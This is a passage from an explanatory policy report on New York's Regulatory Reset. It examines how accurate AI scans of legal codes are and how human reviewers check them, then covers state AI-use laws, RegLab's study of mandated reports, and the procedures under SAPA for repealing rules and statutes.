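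It is harder to predict how well a scan would work on regulations, because all the published tests of STARA used statutes or San Francisco's municipal laws. A regulation often relies on definitions in the statute that authorizes it, so the software may have to attach text from a different code. Without that text, the model could make the kind of mistake STARA made when it lacked context.

The test questions also had right answers. When STARA's results for California differed from the Labor Department's, someone could settle the difference by reading the statute. But some questions in the order, such as whether a penalty is proportionate, have no established answers to check against. For those, people could measure only how often the software's answers match those of a group of reviewers, which means little if the reviewers don't agree with each other.

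LaborBench also differs from a scan in that the right answer to about half of its questions is yes. In a legal code, the relevant provisions may be one in fifty, which makes precision much harder to achieve.

### A worked example

This example is hypothetical and does not describe New York's scan. Suppose a code has 100,000 provisions, of which 2,000 are outdated. A scan with a recall of 0.89, the figure from STARA's corrected LaborBench result, would find 1,780 of the outdated provisions and miss 220. It would also wrongly flag a small share of the other 98,000.

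| | 1% wrongly flagged | 5% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated provisions flagged | 1,780 | 1,780 |
| Other provisions flagged | 980 | 4,900 |
| Total to review | 2,760 | 6,680 |
| Precision | 64% | 27% |

The model finds the same share of outdated provisions in both cases. But at a 5% false-positive rate, nearly three out of four flags are wrong, because far more provisions are current than outdated. If each flag takes 15 minutes to review, the total review time rises from 690 hours to 1,670.

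A single accuracy figure would not show this. The scan that wrongly flags 5% gets about 95% of all provisions right, but a program that flagged nothing would get 98% right without finding a single match. An agency buying such a tool should therefore ask for its precision and recall on a code where matches are rare.

It is unclear which column is more realistic. STARA's corrected LaborBench results work out to wrong answers on about 5% of the questions where the right answer was no. But each of those questions covered a whole body of state law, so the rate per provision must have been lower. In the search for reports to Congress, about 270 wrong flags in the entire US Code would probably be well under 1% of provisions. But "outdated" is much vaguer than "requires a report to Congress", and a model's rate of wrong flags might easily exceed 5% if the question is carelessly worded.

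### How to check for misses

Agencies can measure precision with almost no extra work. They already have to review the flagged provisions, so they only need to record which flags were wrong and why. Measuring recall takes extra work, because someone has to read provisions the scan didn't flag.

In the 1% case, the scan leaves 97,240 provisions unflagged. Suppose reviewers read 300 of them, chosen at random, and find none outdated. If a share *p* of the unflagged provisions is outdated, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unflagged provisions are outdated, but that could still be roughly 970 outdated provisions the scan missed.

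So finding no misses in the sample is compatible with a recall as low as 65%. The true number of misses in the example is 220, and a sample of 300 would contain none of them about half the time. To bring the limit down to 200 misses, reviewers would have to read about 1,450 unflagged provisions and find no misses. At five minutes each, that would take about 120 hours, which seems manageable for a statewide review but not for every small agency.

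Reviewers can learn more in the same hours by sampling some groups of provisions more heavily, such as those the model rejected with hesitant reasoning and those the keyword filter removed. They then have to weight the results by the size of each group, or the estimate for the whole code will be wrong.

A check that takes less work is to test the scan against provisions that people have already found, as Surani and colleagues did. New York could take its agencies' list of nearly 100 candidates and the public's suggestions, then count how many are in the text it searched and how many of those the scan flagged. Finding them all would be only mildly reassuring, since people tend to name the obvious ones, but missing ten would be a clear warning.

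It would also help to run the same search twice with the provisions grouped differently, since Lexis+ AI changed many of its answers. Two people should review some of the flags separately, because frequent disagreement between them would suggest that the question is too vague. Someone also has to check the arithmetic after the model finishes. Surani and colleagues first reported 2,305 federal crimes and later corrected this to 1,983 because of a mistake in removing duplicates.

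### New York's rules on agencies' use of AI

New York has a state policy and a law on how agencies use AI, but neither appears to require an agency to publish an error rate for a scan like this.

The policy, the NYS Office of Information Technology Services' *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), covers state agencies, their employees and third parties. According to a summary in *Catching the AI Wave* (2024), a presentation from the association of state environmental agencies (ECOS), an agency's leaders must approve each AI system, and the agency must list it in an inventory and name someone responsible for it. The agency must consider human oversight and risk assessment, among other things, and may not use a system that makes final decisions automatically.

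The policy probably applies to the scan, since nothing in the summary exempts AI that only assists staff. The scan should satisfy the ban on automated final decisions as long as people really review the flags. It is unclear how well agencies follow the policy. In April 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits the agencies, reported "insufficient central guidance and oversight" to ensure that AI systems were reliable and accurate. The audit, excerpted in Public Personnel Law (2025), also found that the state had no inventory of the AI it was using.

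Governor Hochul signed the LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) in December 2024. In its original form, the act covered software that supported human decisions as well as software that replaced them. It required "meaningful human review" whenever agencies used such software for work that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system's limits, be trained to use it, and have the power to overrule it.

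That version never took effect. In February 2025 Hochul signed amendments that removed the requirements for human review and impact assessments, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. Since July 2025 agencies have had to publish lists of the automated tools they use for employment decisions such as hiring and firing, but that requirement doesn't apply to scanning regulations. An agency could still voluntarily adopt the deleted definition of human review, which would be a sensible standard for the people who check the flags.

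The amended act also requires a public inventory of agencies' AI systems, which could include the scan. The New York State Senate's *S. 822* applies the inventory to AI that may "meaningfully influence the outcome of activities" affecting the public's safety, welfare or rights. Its examples are mostly decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job or a benefit, but the list is not exclusive. A scan that flags a safety rule for repeal could well influence whether the agency keeps it. The state could answer that the agency makes the decision and the scan only suggests where to look. Reading the act to cover the scan still seems better, because agencies are much less likely to reconsider a rule that nobody has flagged.

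It is also unclear whether the inventory covers a tool run by the governor's office instead of an agency. The state must publish the inventory every December 30, so the 2026 edition should show how officials interpret the law. Even if the scan is listed, its entry may include little about accuracy, because the act requires each system's purpose and uses but leaves the other details to the state's technology office.

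The same amendments bar agencies from transferring employees' existing duties to an AI system. The scan probably doesn't break this rule, since no employee had the job of reading the whole code, and agency staff still do the reviewing. Letting software decide which regulations to repeal would be harder to defend.

A later law would have gone further. Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07599* (2025). An earlier version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 7599-B* (2025), also covered tools that "support" decisions. It required agencies to test them for accuracy and publish the results, which is nearly what an outsider would need to judge the scan.

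Three weeks after the law was signed, its sponsor introduced a bill to repeal its main provisions (New York State Senate, *S. 8831*, 2026). It is unclear whether the repeal passed. Either way, the law's accuracy tests could not have applied to the July scan, because they were not due to take effect until December 19, 2026.

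## Deciding what to keep, change or end

Once the scan has flagged a provision, someone has to find out what it does in practice and who would miss it. Usually neither answer is in the legal text. For example, *N.Y. Executive Law Section 424*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a state office to "make an annual report to the governor and legislature" with its recommendations. The section is one sentence long and has no end date, and a reviewer can't tell from it whether the report is essential or has gone unread for twenty years.

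### From a flag to a decision

It is unclear who in each New York agency makes the final decision, or whether an agency must explain why it kept a rule. The best guide is RegLab's work on mandated reports in California and Maryland, which *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States* (Ho, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

A language model used the 15 facts that STARA extracted about each flagged report to estimate which agency was responsible and whether the requirement was still active. Staff need to check these estimates because the software processed one section of law at a time. If the Legislature had ended a report through a different section, the list could still show it as active.

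Agency staff then told RegLab which entries were reports. In both states they thought the early lists included too much, so RegLab narrowed its definition. A broad search of California's code produced over 14,000 possible reports, many of them routine exchanges of information, while the narrower search produced about 3,800. The broad search found 97% of the reports in the state's own database, and the narrow one found 92%. For an agency with few staff, missing a few more reports is probably worth it to avoid reading 10,000 more entries.

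Finally, the agencies answered a survey about the cost, impact and relevance of each report, though the people answering may have been the ones who would have less work if a report ended. New York's agencies would need similar evidence for mandated reports. For regulations, they would also need enforcement records, complaints, and the views of the people each rule protects.

The governor's office can probably overrule an agency in either direction, since the governor appoints the heads of most state agencies. But it can't end a report that a statute requires unless the legislature acts. The Federal Reserve has the same problem with Congress. It still has to report every year on the Presidential $1 Coin Program, although the coins stopped being minted for circulation in 2011. According to Stanford RegLab's *America Has 3 Billion Words of Legal Code Riddled with ‘Policy Sludge’*, the Fed asks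 every year to drop the report, without success.

### Rules, fees and boards

Obsolete rules are the easiest to decide on. The agency has to confirm that nobody relies on them and that no other provision refers to them. Early candidates, according to City & State (2026), included pandemic-era rules and gender-based working restrictions from the 1970s that the state no longer enforces. Lack of enforcement doesn't by itself show that a rule is obsolete, though, because an agency may have stopped enforcing a useful rule when it ran short of inspectors.

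It is much harder to decide what to do with a costly rule that still serves a purpose. Macris and Oberfield report that New York plans to shorten the training program for nursing home administrators from twelve months to nine. This should make it easier to fill the jobs, but it puts residents at risk if the last three months were useful. The health department could look for evidence in states with shorter programs, or compare inspection results for nursing homes whose administrators had different amounts of training.

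An agency can also ease part of a rule and keep the rest. In October the state's child care agency announced that experienced educators with a recognized credential could become directors without a higher degree. Required supervision and staffing ratios remain, according to *New York advances 75 reforms* (2026).

When reviewing a fee or penalty, the agency has to ask what the charge is meant to achieve and whether a smaller one would be enough. New York students at community colleges who missed a 30-day deadline for residency paperwork could be charged out-of-state tuition, which might cost them over $5,000 with no refund. The State University of New York is replacing this with a late fee. Colleges still need the paperwork, but a much smaller charge will probably get most students to file it. The university could check by comparing how many students file on time before and after the change.

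Preventing a new board is easier than dissolving an existing one. In late 2023, Governor Hochul vetoed a set of proposed study commissions, including one on AI, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview New York*. An agency should check who sits on a board before asking the Legislature to dissolve it. If patients or tenants have seats, giving the board's work to agency staff may preserve the work but take away those members' right to be consulted.

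### RegLab's study of mandated reports

Ho and colleagues searched more than 500 million words of statutes from all 50 states. They counted a provision only if it required a state executive body to give a substantive written report to the public or to a state-level legislative or executive body.

The search was simpler than STARA's full design. It worked on whole sections and did not attach definitions, cross-references or text from higher levels of the code. It also used a keyword filter with 16 patterns, such as "submit", "report" and "publish". Of 1,831 reports in California's database that the search should have found, the filter removed 27 and the model rejected another 115.

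The researchers also checked 200 provisions from five other states by hand. STARA had flagged 15 of them, one wrongly, and had arguably missed one other. As Ho and colleagues point out, this sample is too small to establish how accurate the search was.

The search found 47,305 possible reports in 41,925 provisions, or about 950 per state. States that vote Democratic tend to have more, even after adjusting for the size of their governments, but partisanship explains only 1.4% of the variation.

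The study's appendix gives a total for New York, and RegLab has put the full dataset online. The total may include some duplicates because New York has "unconsolidated" laws outside its main code, some of which amend laws inside it. Ho and colleagues' evidence on growth, filing rates and costs comes from California and Maryland, not New York.

**Growth in California.** California's count has risen steeply:

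| Year | Reporting requirements |
|---|---|
| 1940 | fewer than 10 |
| 1970 | about 60 |
| 1985 | about 250 |
| 2000 | about 700 |
| 2025 | about 3,800 |

The increase since 2000 is over 400%, while the state's workforce grew far more slowly. From 2005 to 2017, the number of new requirements per state employee rose by about 8.5% a year.

These figures probably overstate the growth. RegLab had no old versions of the code, so it could date only the requirements still in it. If the Legislature created a reporting requirement in 1990 and repealed it in 2005, the total for 2000 omits it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, but nobody knows how many such requirements there were. There would have been no growth since 2000 only if the Legislature had repealed about 3,100 older requirements, which seems very unlikely.

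**Reports that agencies may never have filed.** The 30% figure comes from 797 recurring reports that appear in both RegLab's results and California's database. For 239 of them, the database has no record of the agency ever filing one. Agencies may have sent some of these somewhere else, and others may be due only every few years.

A smaller problem is that the 30% figure is too low, because the researchers removed 31 recently enacted or amended requirements from the unfiled reports but not from the 797. Removing them from both would give at least 31%.

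Staff at four Maryland agencies marked nearly 20% of their reports as candidates for elimination or consolidation. The study's abstract describes all of these as reports to remove, which overstates the finding, since consolidating two reports can keep all the information in both. One official wanted to combine several reports on crises into one. Other reports were obsolete, such as one on a heating oil tank program that had closed.

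Reports at California's Government Operations Agency took 10 to 3,500 hours of staff time a year and cost $102 to about $871,700. The most expensive was the state's annual IT Strategic Plan.

The plan is a poor example of waste. People downloaded it over 31,000 times between January and August 2025, so it cost at most $28 per download. California would also need to plan its computer systems even if no law required a report, so repealing the requirement would save much less than $871,700. A report on jet fuel costs only $2,251 a quarter but gets just five downloads a year, which is about $1,800 per download.

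The study estimates that reports could cost the federal government over $1 billion a year. Ho and colleagues extrapolate this figure from costs in the 1980s and describe it as a heuristic. It gives no basis for estimating a total for New York.

### Reports that few people read

Ho and colleagues argue that legislators can't read all the reports they ask for. Maryland's legislative library cataloged 1,503 reports for fiscal 2023, totaling about 42,000 pages. The researchers estimate that reading them all would take 3.5 to 14 weeks, and the legislative session lasts 13 weeks. Even the 14-week estimate assumes fast reading, because at their figure of 300 words a page, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 21 weeks.

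No legislator has to read all the reports. Split equally among Maryland's 188 legislators, they would come to about 220 pages per person. Committees also specialize, so a report on fire safety in old apartment towers may serve its purpose if the few people writing the fire safety bill read it.

A report can also be valuable when hardly anyone reads it. A health group can use Maryland's annual report on maternal deaths to show where mothers are dying and press for changes that help thousands of people. An agency that has to publish such figures must also collect them, and may try harder to improve them. Years later, a court or an inquiry may need a series of annual figures that nobody looked at when they came out. A Maryland report on forestry helps the state qualify for federal money.

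Reports that watchdogs want are often the ones an agency would most like to drop. For example, the original version of the LOADinG Act would have required agencies to send assessments of their AI software to the governor and legislative leaders and post them online (Insurance Journal, 2024). Most people would never have read those assessments, but they would have been the obvious place to look for the error rate of a scan like New York's.

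Failure to file a report doesn't show that the report is useless either. In Kansas City, a 2021 audit of special districts found that a third had not published budgets and a quarter had not filed annual reports, although state law required both. The city council responded by tightening the rules. Better Cities Project's *When Government Reports Become the Problem* criticizes the city for adding requirements without asking whether more reports would help. That is a fair question in general, but it seems reasonable to insist that districts publish their missing budgets.

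The researchers do not propose that states cut every little-read report. Daniel Ho told The New York Times that some are important even if few people read them. He worries that the others take staff time away from more useful work, and that writing them can be demoralizing. Too many reports can also hide the important ones. In 2023 San Francisco's planning department overstated evictions by about 1,600, a 40% error, without anyone noticing.

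Some reports also lose their audience when the legislator who wanted them leaves. David Chiu, a former California legislator, told the researchers that requiring a report can be a strategy when legislators lack the votes for a substantive law. Such a report may have had little purpose beyond keeping attention on an issue.

Ho and colleagues therefore want states to collect data on what each report costs and how much people use it. This is sensible, but downloads are a weak measure of use. They miss copies that agencies send directly to committees, and a download that leads to a front-page story counts the same as an accidental one. An agency could learn more by asking the named recipients when they last used the report and what they would do without it. It could also announce that it wants to end the report and see who objects. If the report takes only a few hours a year to produce and one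 group depends on it, the agency should probably keep it.

### The public's suggestions

Besides taking suggestions through its website, the state planned to have officials meet small business owners and others, according to LI Life Politics. The state received nearly 4,000 submissions from all 62 counties, and several helped shape the changes announced in October, according to *New York advances 75 reforms*. It is unclear how officials sorted the submissions or how many came from businesses.

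The 4,000 submissions came from every county, but they average only 65 per county, or about one for every 5,000 residents. The county coverage also doesn't show which kinds of people responded.

Businesses were probably overrepresented. They had more help, including a guide to taking part from the law firm Nixon Peabody, *New York launches EXPRESS NY initiative* (2026). NFIB, the small-business lobby, wrote in *Express NY Program Rolls Out First Wave of Regulatory Reforms* that the June changes followed input from "state agencies and businesses". Ho and colleagues cite research showing that business interests submit most public comments on agency rules. New York's website was open to anyone with an idea, so the imbalance may have been smaller there.

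Nursing home residents, tenants, people without internet access and people who speak little English were probably underrepresented, although some of them depend on rules that others find burdensome. The state had also asked which rules to change, so people satisfied with a rule had little reason to write.

The website also stopped taking ideas three months before Executive Order 61, so people couldn't use it to respond to what agencies would consider under the order. They can still comment when an agency formally proposes to repeal a regulation, but by then the agency will usually have made up its mind.

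Organized groups have their own priorities. The New York Association of Towns, for example, called for modernizing the rules on public notices in its statement supporting the order. Publishing a notice takes a town time and money, but it may be the only warning a resident gets of a hearing about the lot next door.

It is unclear whether New York's unions, environmental groups or open-government groups object to the order. They would have reason to look closely at cuts to rules on workplace safety or pollution, and to reports on how agencies perform. A group letter posted by the Citizens Budget Commission (2022), which studies New York's public finances, called for annual plans on agency transparency, including the number of pending public records requests. The letter, which predates EXPRESS NY, recommended that a statute ideally require these plans. An agency might well consider such a plan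 a burden.

### The model statute

Ho and colleagues wrote a model law, the Streamlining Administrative Reporting Act, that states could adopt to keep useless reports from accumulating. Its main provisions are:

- A new reporting requirement expires after five years unless the legislature sets a different period or renews it.
- When a program ends, the agency writes one final report on it and the requirement lapses.
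- A bill that creates a report must include a rough estimate of the staff time and money it will take, which the agency updates each year.
- A public digital repository holds all reports except confidential ones, names the law behind each report and counts downloads.

The five-year limit would do little about New York's existing reports because it applies only to new requirements. It also exempts reports that federal law or the state constitution requires. The rule on ended programs could remove some older reports, but agencies and legislators would still have to review the rest.

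California has tried something similar. Since 2010, bills that require reports to the Legislature have had to include an end date for the requirement, generally within four years (Micheli, 2022, *Automatic Repeal of Reporting Requirements in California Bills*). Yet the state enacted over 350 new reporting requirements in 2024. An end date limits how long a requirement lasts, but it doesn't stop legislators from adding more. They can also override the limit in a later bill, because one legislature can't bind the next.

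Automatic expiry could end good reports as well as bad ones. An agency that dislikes scrutiny would only have to wait for a report to expire, while the people who use it would have to notice the deadline and get a bill passed. A legislature that created 350 reports in a year could face 350 renewal decisions five years later. It might renew them all in one bill, but then it wouldn't be reviewing each report.

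The case for the repository is stronger, since it would help people find the reports they need and see which ones are missing. A 2022 law required the federal government to create one, but Ho and colleagues put the share of required reports in it at under 10%. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (2026) likewise concluded that the repository works but lacks most of the reports that agencies must send Congress. It also found that the official list of required reports omits some that agencies file.

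Building the website is therefore easier than keeping the list of requirements up to date and chasing missing reports. Staff at the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library track the requirements and obtain copies of the reports, according to the library's *Mandates Search*. Users can search by statute, due date or the date a report arrived. New York could start its own list with the results of the scan.

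Tracking costs is also worthwhile, but an annual update for every report is itself a new reporting requirement. The model law allows approximate figures to limit the work. New York could reduce it further by asking for updates only on expensive reports, since a report that takes ten hours doesn't need a new estimate every year.

The model law would also let an agency replace a written report with a public dashboard (a web page of regularly updated figures) that serves the same purpose. This would suit a report like Maryland's on tree expert licenses, which contains only numbers. But new figures may overwrite the old ones, so the state should keep dated copies for anyone who needs to see what an agency published in earlier years.

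## How a rule or statute is lawfully removed

After an agency decides to drop a requirement, someone with the legal power to remove it must do so, and that is rarely the governor. Section 102 of SAPA, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), excludes the governor from its definition of an agency. It also counts the repeal of a rule as a rule, so an agency must follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to make one.

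Executive Order 61 can therefore make agencies start repealing rules, but it can't repeal any itself. If Governor Hochul signed an order declaring a hundred regulations void, people would almost certainly still have to obey them. Newsday wrote that Hochul "struck down the regulations" in one round of changes. That can't be right for any formal rule on the list, though it may fairly describe a policy that an agency had already withdrawn.

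Governor Mario Cuomo's older Executive Order 108 had similar limits. According to the excerpt in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, it directed working groups to revise regulations where necessary but only to recommend changes to statutes.

The route for removing a requirement depends on where it comes from:

| Source of the requirement | How to remove it | Minimum wait under SAPA |
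|---|---|---|
| Internal policy, guidance or explanatory form | The agency changes it | None |
| Regulation | Ordinary rule making | 60 days |
| Regulation that no one is likely to defend | Consensus rule making | 60 days |
| Statute | A bill in the Legislature | SAPA doesn't apply |

### Policies, forms and small fees

Among other things, Section 102 excludes from the definition of a rule any internal agency management that doesn't directly and significantly affect the public's rights or the procedures available to the public. It also excludes forms, instructions and policy statements that merely explain and have no legal effect. An agency can rewrite these at any time.

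The exclusion does not let an agency drop a requirement from a form if the requirement comes from a regulation. The agency has to amend the regulation first, so someone reviewing forms has to trace each instruction to its source before promising a quick change.

SAPA's definition of a rule also excludes fees under $100 and larger fees that would bring in no more than $1,000 a year in total. If an agency set the $25 fee for taking a dog hunting, it could probably drop the fee without a rule making. The definition excludes fees set by statute too, but only the Legislature can change those. It is unclear whether the dog fee was set by an agency or by statute.

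Section 202-e of New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, as published on Public.Law, already requires agencies to review their guidance at least once every five years and get feedback from the people it affects. The duty covers only guidance on which the agency "currently relies". Nobody has relied on Y2K guidelines since early 2000, so an agency could have left them alone for 25 years without breaking this rule.

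### Ordinary rule making

Most regulations have to go through the full procedure in section 202, which the New York State Senate's *Rule making procedure* (2020) sets out. For a repeal, it works like this:

1. The agency sends a notice of proposed rule making to the secretary of state, who publishes it in the State Register, a weekly journal of official notices.
2. The public has at least 60 days to comment. If another statute requires a hearing, the notice must appear at least 60 days before the hearing, and comments stay open for at least five days after it.
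3. If the agency makes a substantial revision, it publishes a new notice and takes comments for at least another 45 days.
4. The agency files the repeal with the secretary of state and publishes a notice of adoption, which gives the date the repeal takes effect.

The first notice must cite the statute that gives the agency its authority and include the text of the proposal, or a summary if the text is over 2,000 words. It must also include a regulatory impact statement under section 202-a, an analysis of the effect on small businesses under section 202-b, and an analysis of the effect on rural areas under section 202-bb. Section 201-a separately covers the impact on jobs.

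Most of the paperwork an agency must complete to repeal a rule seems designed to protect people from new burdens, and a repeal can create those too. If an agency repeals a rule on heating in apartments, landlords save money and tenants get cold. The agency should have to consider both effects in its impact statement.

The agency must also send each notice to the leaders of both houses of the Legislature and to the Administrative Regulations Review Commission, a legislative body. According to the New York State Register (2026), the commission examines whether a proposal complies with the Legislature's intent and how it affects the economy and the people concerned. The commission can't veto a repeal under section 202, but the agency must respond to its comments along with everyone else's. In its published assessment, the agency must summarize the issues people raised and explain why it rejected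 any significant alternatives.

An agency can't adopt a proposal until the day after the comment period ends, so the process takes at least two months and can take much longer. In a typical example from the New York State Register (2015), the civil service agency proposed a change to military leave for state employees on April 1, 2015, filed it on October 13, and put it into effect on October 28, almost seven months after the proposal.

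A proposal also expires if the agency hasn't adopted it within 365 days of the notice or the last public hearing, whichever is later. A revised notice in the final 90 days adds another 90 days. An agency with hundreds of flagged rules would therefore be unwise to propose them all at once, because the same few lawyers may have to finish them all before the proposals expire.

Section 202 has an emergency procedure that skips the wait, but it is of little use for this kind of review. The agency has to find that acting immediately is necessary for public health, safety or general welfare, which would be hard to justify for a rule that nobody has used for decades. The emergency rule also normally lasts no more than 90 days unless the agency renews it or completes the usual procedure.

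### Consensus rule making

An agency can use a consensus rule for changes that are unlikely to draw objections. Section 102(11) allows this if the change merely repeals provisions that no longer apply to anyone, carries out a statute that leaves the agency no choice, or is technical or "otherwise non-controversial".

The agency can then skip the hearing, the regulatory impact statement, and the small-business and rural analyses. It must instead explain clearly and concisely why no one is likely to object. It still has to publish the notice and wait 60 days for comments, so the consensus procedure reduces paperwork more than it saves time.

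If anyone objects during those 60 days, the agency must withdraw the notice. The objection doesn't have to be a good one, and section 202 sets no minimum number of objectors. The agency can then propose the same change under the ordinary procedure, but it has to identify the earlier notice and briefly describe the objection. It can't revise the consensus rule to satisfy the objector, because section 202(4-a) forbids revised notices for consensus rules.

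One person can thus force an agency to do the full analysis and wait at least another 60 days, but can't block the repeal for good. This seems a sensible balance, since an objection delays the repeal of an obsolete rule by only a few months, and if the rule isn't obsolete, the objector has pointed out the agency's mistake. Comments from legislators count as public comments under the act, so an objection from a single member of the Assembly should be enough too.

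Silence proves very little, because few people read the State Register and someone who benefits from an old rule may not know it exists. Section 202(6-a) helps a bit by requiring agencies to notify anyone who has asked in writing to hear about rules that may affect them. Paper requests lapse every December 31, while electronic ones continue until the person cancels them. A tenants' group or union that wants to follow the Regulatory Reset should therefore email its request to each relevant agency.

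Many of the simplest flags would suit this procedure, such as a rule naming an agency that no longer exists. A change that lets people file by email as well as by fax should also qualify, since nobody loses the old option. But an agency shouldn't use a consensus rule to remove a costly rule that still protects someone, even if it has good reasons to remove it. For example, residents' families could reasonably object to the plan to shorten training for nursing home administrators, so if that change needs a rule making, the agency should use the ordinary kind.

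### The Labor Department's notice of June 17, 2026

The Labor Department used the consensus procedure for one of the first batches of repeals under EXPRESS NY. The full notice, LAB-24-26-00009-P, is on the New York Public Personnel Law blog (NYPPL). All the repeals are in Title 12, the labor title of the state's regulations. The chapter names below come from Justia's September 2024 version of the *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*.

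| Chapter of Title 12 | What the department proposed to repeal |
|---|---|
| I, Industrial Board of Appeals | Parts 12, 36, 38, 50 and 82 |
| II, Division of Labor Standards | Subchapter A and Parts 175, 176, 185 and 187 |
| IV, Resolution of Labor Disputes | Subchapter C |
| IX, Manpower Services Division | Subchapter B |
| XIII, Membership in Council of Contracting Agencies | The whole chapter |
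| XIV | The whole chapter |

The department also wanted to rename Chapter IX "Apprenticeship and Training". Justia's list skips Chapter XIV, so that chapter may already have been empty, or Justia's copy may be incomplete.

To justify using the consensus procedure, the department stated that it "does not and cannot use" these regulations and argued that repealing them would only reorganize its regulations. The word "cannot" matters because a department may choose not to use a rule that still protects workers, but repealing a rule it has lost the power to use takes nothing away from anyone.

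The notice doesn't include the reason the department can't use them, though, or a description of each one. To check, a worker would have to look up every part in the code or ask the department for the text. New York's old rule about permits for women working after midnight could be among these parts, but a reader can't tell from the part numbers. The explanation probably satisfies the law, because the secretary of state has to reject notices that don't substantially comply with section 202, and this one was published. Still, one line on each part would have made the notice far more useful.

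The department also decided it didn't need a full job impact statement, because repealing rules it couldn't use would not have a substantial adverse effect on jobs. It had to address job impact even in a consensus rule making, because section 202's exemption for consensus rules covers the small-business and rural analyses but doesn't mention the job impact requirement in section 201-a.

According to the notice, the repeals were not yet under consideration when the department submitted its regulatory agenda, an advance list of planned rule makings. The Labor Department and several others must submit an agenda under section 202-d (Public.Law, *N.Y. State Administrative Procedure Act Law Section 202-D*). Anyone who relied on the agenda for early warning would have missed these repeals.

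Hochul had announced the changes on June 15, two days before the notice appeared. NFIB counted 15 labor regulations in the first wave. That number may come from the notice, which lists 14 items to repeal and one chapter to rename. If so, it is a count of listed items rather than individual regulations, since a single subchapter can contain many regulations.

Section 202 does not stop a governor from announcing a repeal before an agency proposes it, but announcing it early gives people the impression that the decision is final just before the state asks for their views. The harm was probably small in this case, because the rules were supposedly useless and one objection would still have stopped the consensus procedure.

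However, a letter defending Part 38 would have held up the other 13 repeals as well. The department put everything in one notice, and section 202 requires an agency to withdraw the notice, with no provision for withdrawing only the disputed part. Separate notices would avoid this but add some repetitive paperwork. They seem worthwhile for any item the agency has doubts about.

The sixtieth day after publication was Sunday, August 16. The State Register extends a weekend deadline to the following Monday, so the department could have adopted the repeals on August 18 at the earliest. The proposal expires if the department does not adopt it by June 17, 2027.

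It is unclear whether the department has adopted them. In late October, *New York trying to purge some outdated regulations* (King, 2026) described rules about Y2K and women in the workforce as "being cleared" from the state's books, which suggests that some repeals were still in progress but doesn't show which ones. The notice of adoption should be numbered LAB-24-26-00009-A, with an A for "adopted" in place of the P for "proposed". Anyone can look for it in issues of the State Register from late August 2026 onward.

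### The existing duty to review old rules

New York already had a law meant to stop regulations from piling up like this. Section 207 of the State Administrative Procedure Act (SAPA) requires an agency to review each rule by the fifth calendar year after adopting it, and every five years after that (Public.Law, *N.Y. State Administrative Procedure Act Law Section 207*). The first review is normally due by the third year if the rule originally needed a small-business analysis, a rural analysis or a job impact statement.

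Each January the agency must list the rules due for review that year, explain why each is still needed, and give the public at least 45 days to comment. It must publish its reasons for keeping any rule unchanged and start a rule making for any rule it wants to modify.

On paper, section 207 is stricter than Executive Order 61, at least as Orrick describes the order, because it sets deadlines and makes agencies publicly defend the rules they keep. But it covers only rules adopted on or after the date it took effect, so the oldest rules, which are the most likely to be obsolete, never come up for review. That may be why a "Manpower Services Division" remained in the Labor Department's regulations until 2026. The section also exempts consensus rules, so a provision that was uncontroversial when adopted can remain in the regulations indefinitely without review.

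The Regulatory Reset is therefore most useful for rules that predate section 207. For newer rules, the agency should already have published a justification. Reviewers could start by reading it, and if it is missing, that would be useful to know.

### Challenging a repeal in court

People who miss the comment period can still challenge a rule in court. Under section 202(8), in Justia's *Rule Making Procedure* (2022), they have four months from the date the rule takes effect to sue on the ground that the agency didn't follow the procedural requirements of sections 202, 202-a and 202-b. The same deadline applies to a repeal, since a repeal counts as a rule.

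The agency only needs to have complied substantially with the rulemaking procedure, so a small mistake or an accidental failure to notify someone won't undo a repeal. A challenge would be more promising if the agency adopted a consensus rule despite receiving an objection, or left out the impact statement for a repeal that was plainly controversial.

Section 101-a of the Executive Law requires agencies to notify the Legislature of proposed repeals (Public.Law, *N.Y. Executive Law Section 101-A*). If an agency doesn't do this properly, the leader of either the Senate or the Assembly has a separate right to sue to invalidate the repeal, again within four months.

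A court can also review the substance of a repeal. Section 205 of SAPA, listed in the New York State Senate's *Rule Making* (2022), provides a right to judicial review of rules. Challengers often sue under Article 78 of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary and capricious or based on an error of law. An agency would make an error of law if, for example, it repealed its only regulation on a subject that a statute requires it to regulate.

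Whether a decision is arbitrary depends largely on the agency's reasons, and courts usually defer to agencies that give sensible ones. But if an agency repealed a safety rule and could show only that software had flagged it, a judge might well ask what else the agency had considered. Reviewers therefore have a practical reason to write down what they checked and whom they asked, even when the answer seems obvious.

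### Repealing a statute: Assembly bill A9423

Removing a statute, unlike a rule, requires a bill that passes both houses and gets the governor's signature. Plural's *A 1142* gives the dates for one technical bill, which required gender-neutral terms in state law. The bill went to an Assembly committee on January 13, 2023, and came out on February 28. The Assembly passed it on May 17 and the Senate on May 22. Hochul signed it on June 25, more than five months after it went to committee.

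Assemblyman Alex Bores's bill, A9423, which came out of his own scan of New York's statutes, is the best test so far of whether the Legislature will act on an AI search. The Business Council of New York State backed it. Its president, Heather Mulligan, told Bloomberg Government that the bill was a first step to "get rid of the junk", and wrote the commentary *Steamboats and telegraphs?* with Bores to argue for it. The alliance is useful because a Democratic legislator and a business lobby can each reassure people who would distrust the other.

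The original bill, the New York State Assembly's *An act to repeal certain provisions of the general business law* (2025), would have changed the 36 bodies of state law named in its title. It would have ended the power of village boards to have absent trustees arrested and brought to meetings. It would also have removed the Grand Army of the Republic, an organization of Union Civil War veterans, from the groups whose holiday expenses towns can pay. BillTrack50 also lists provisions on tuberculosis hospitals and lantern slides.

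In March 2026 the bill shrank to 12 short sections affecting seven bodies of law. It no longer covers the telegraph rules mentioned in the commentary, but it would still repeal the elevator chair rule in section 203-b of the Labor Law. The steamboat rule is harder to trace, because section 10-B of the General Business Law doesn't appear in the bill. The bill would repeal section 163 of that law, which may be the same provision.

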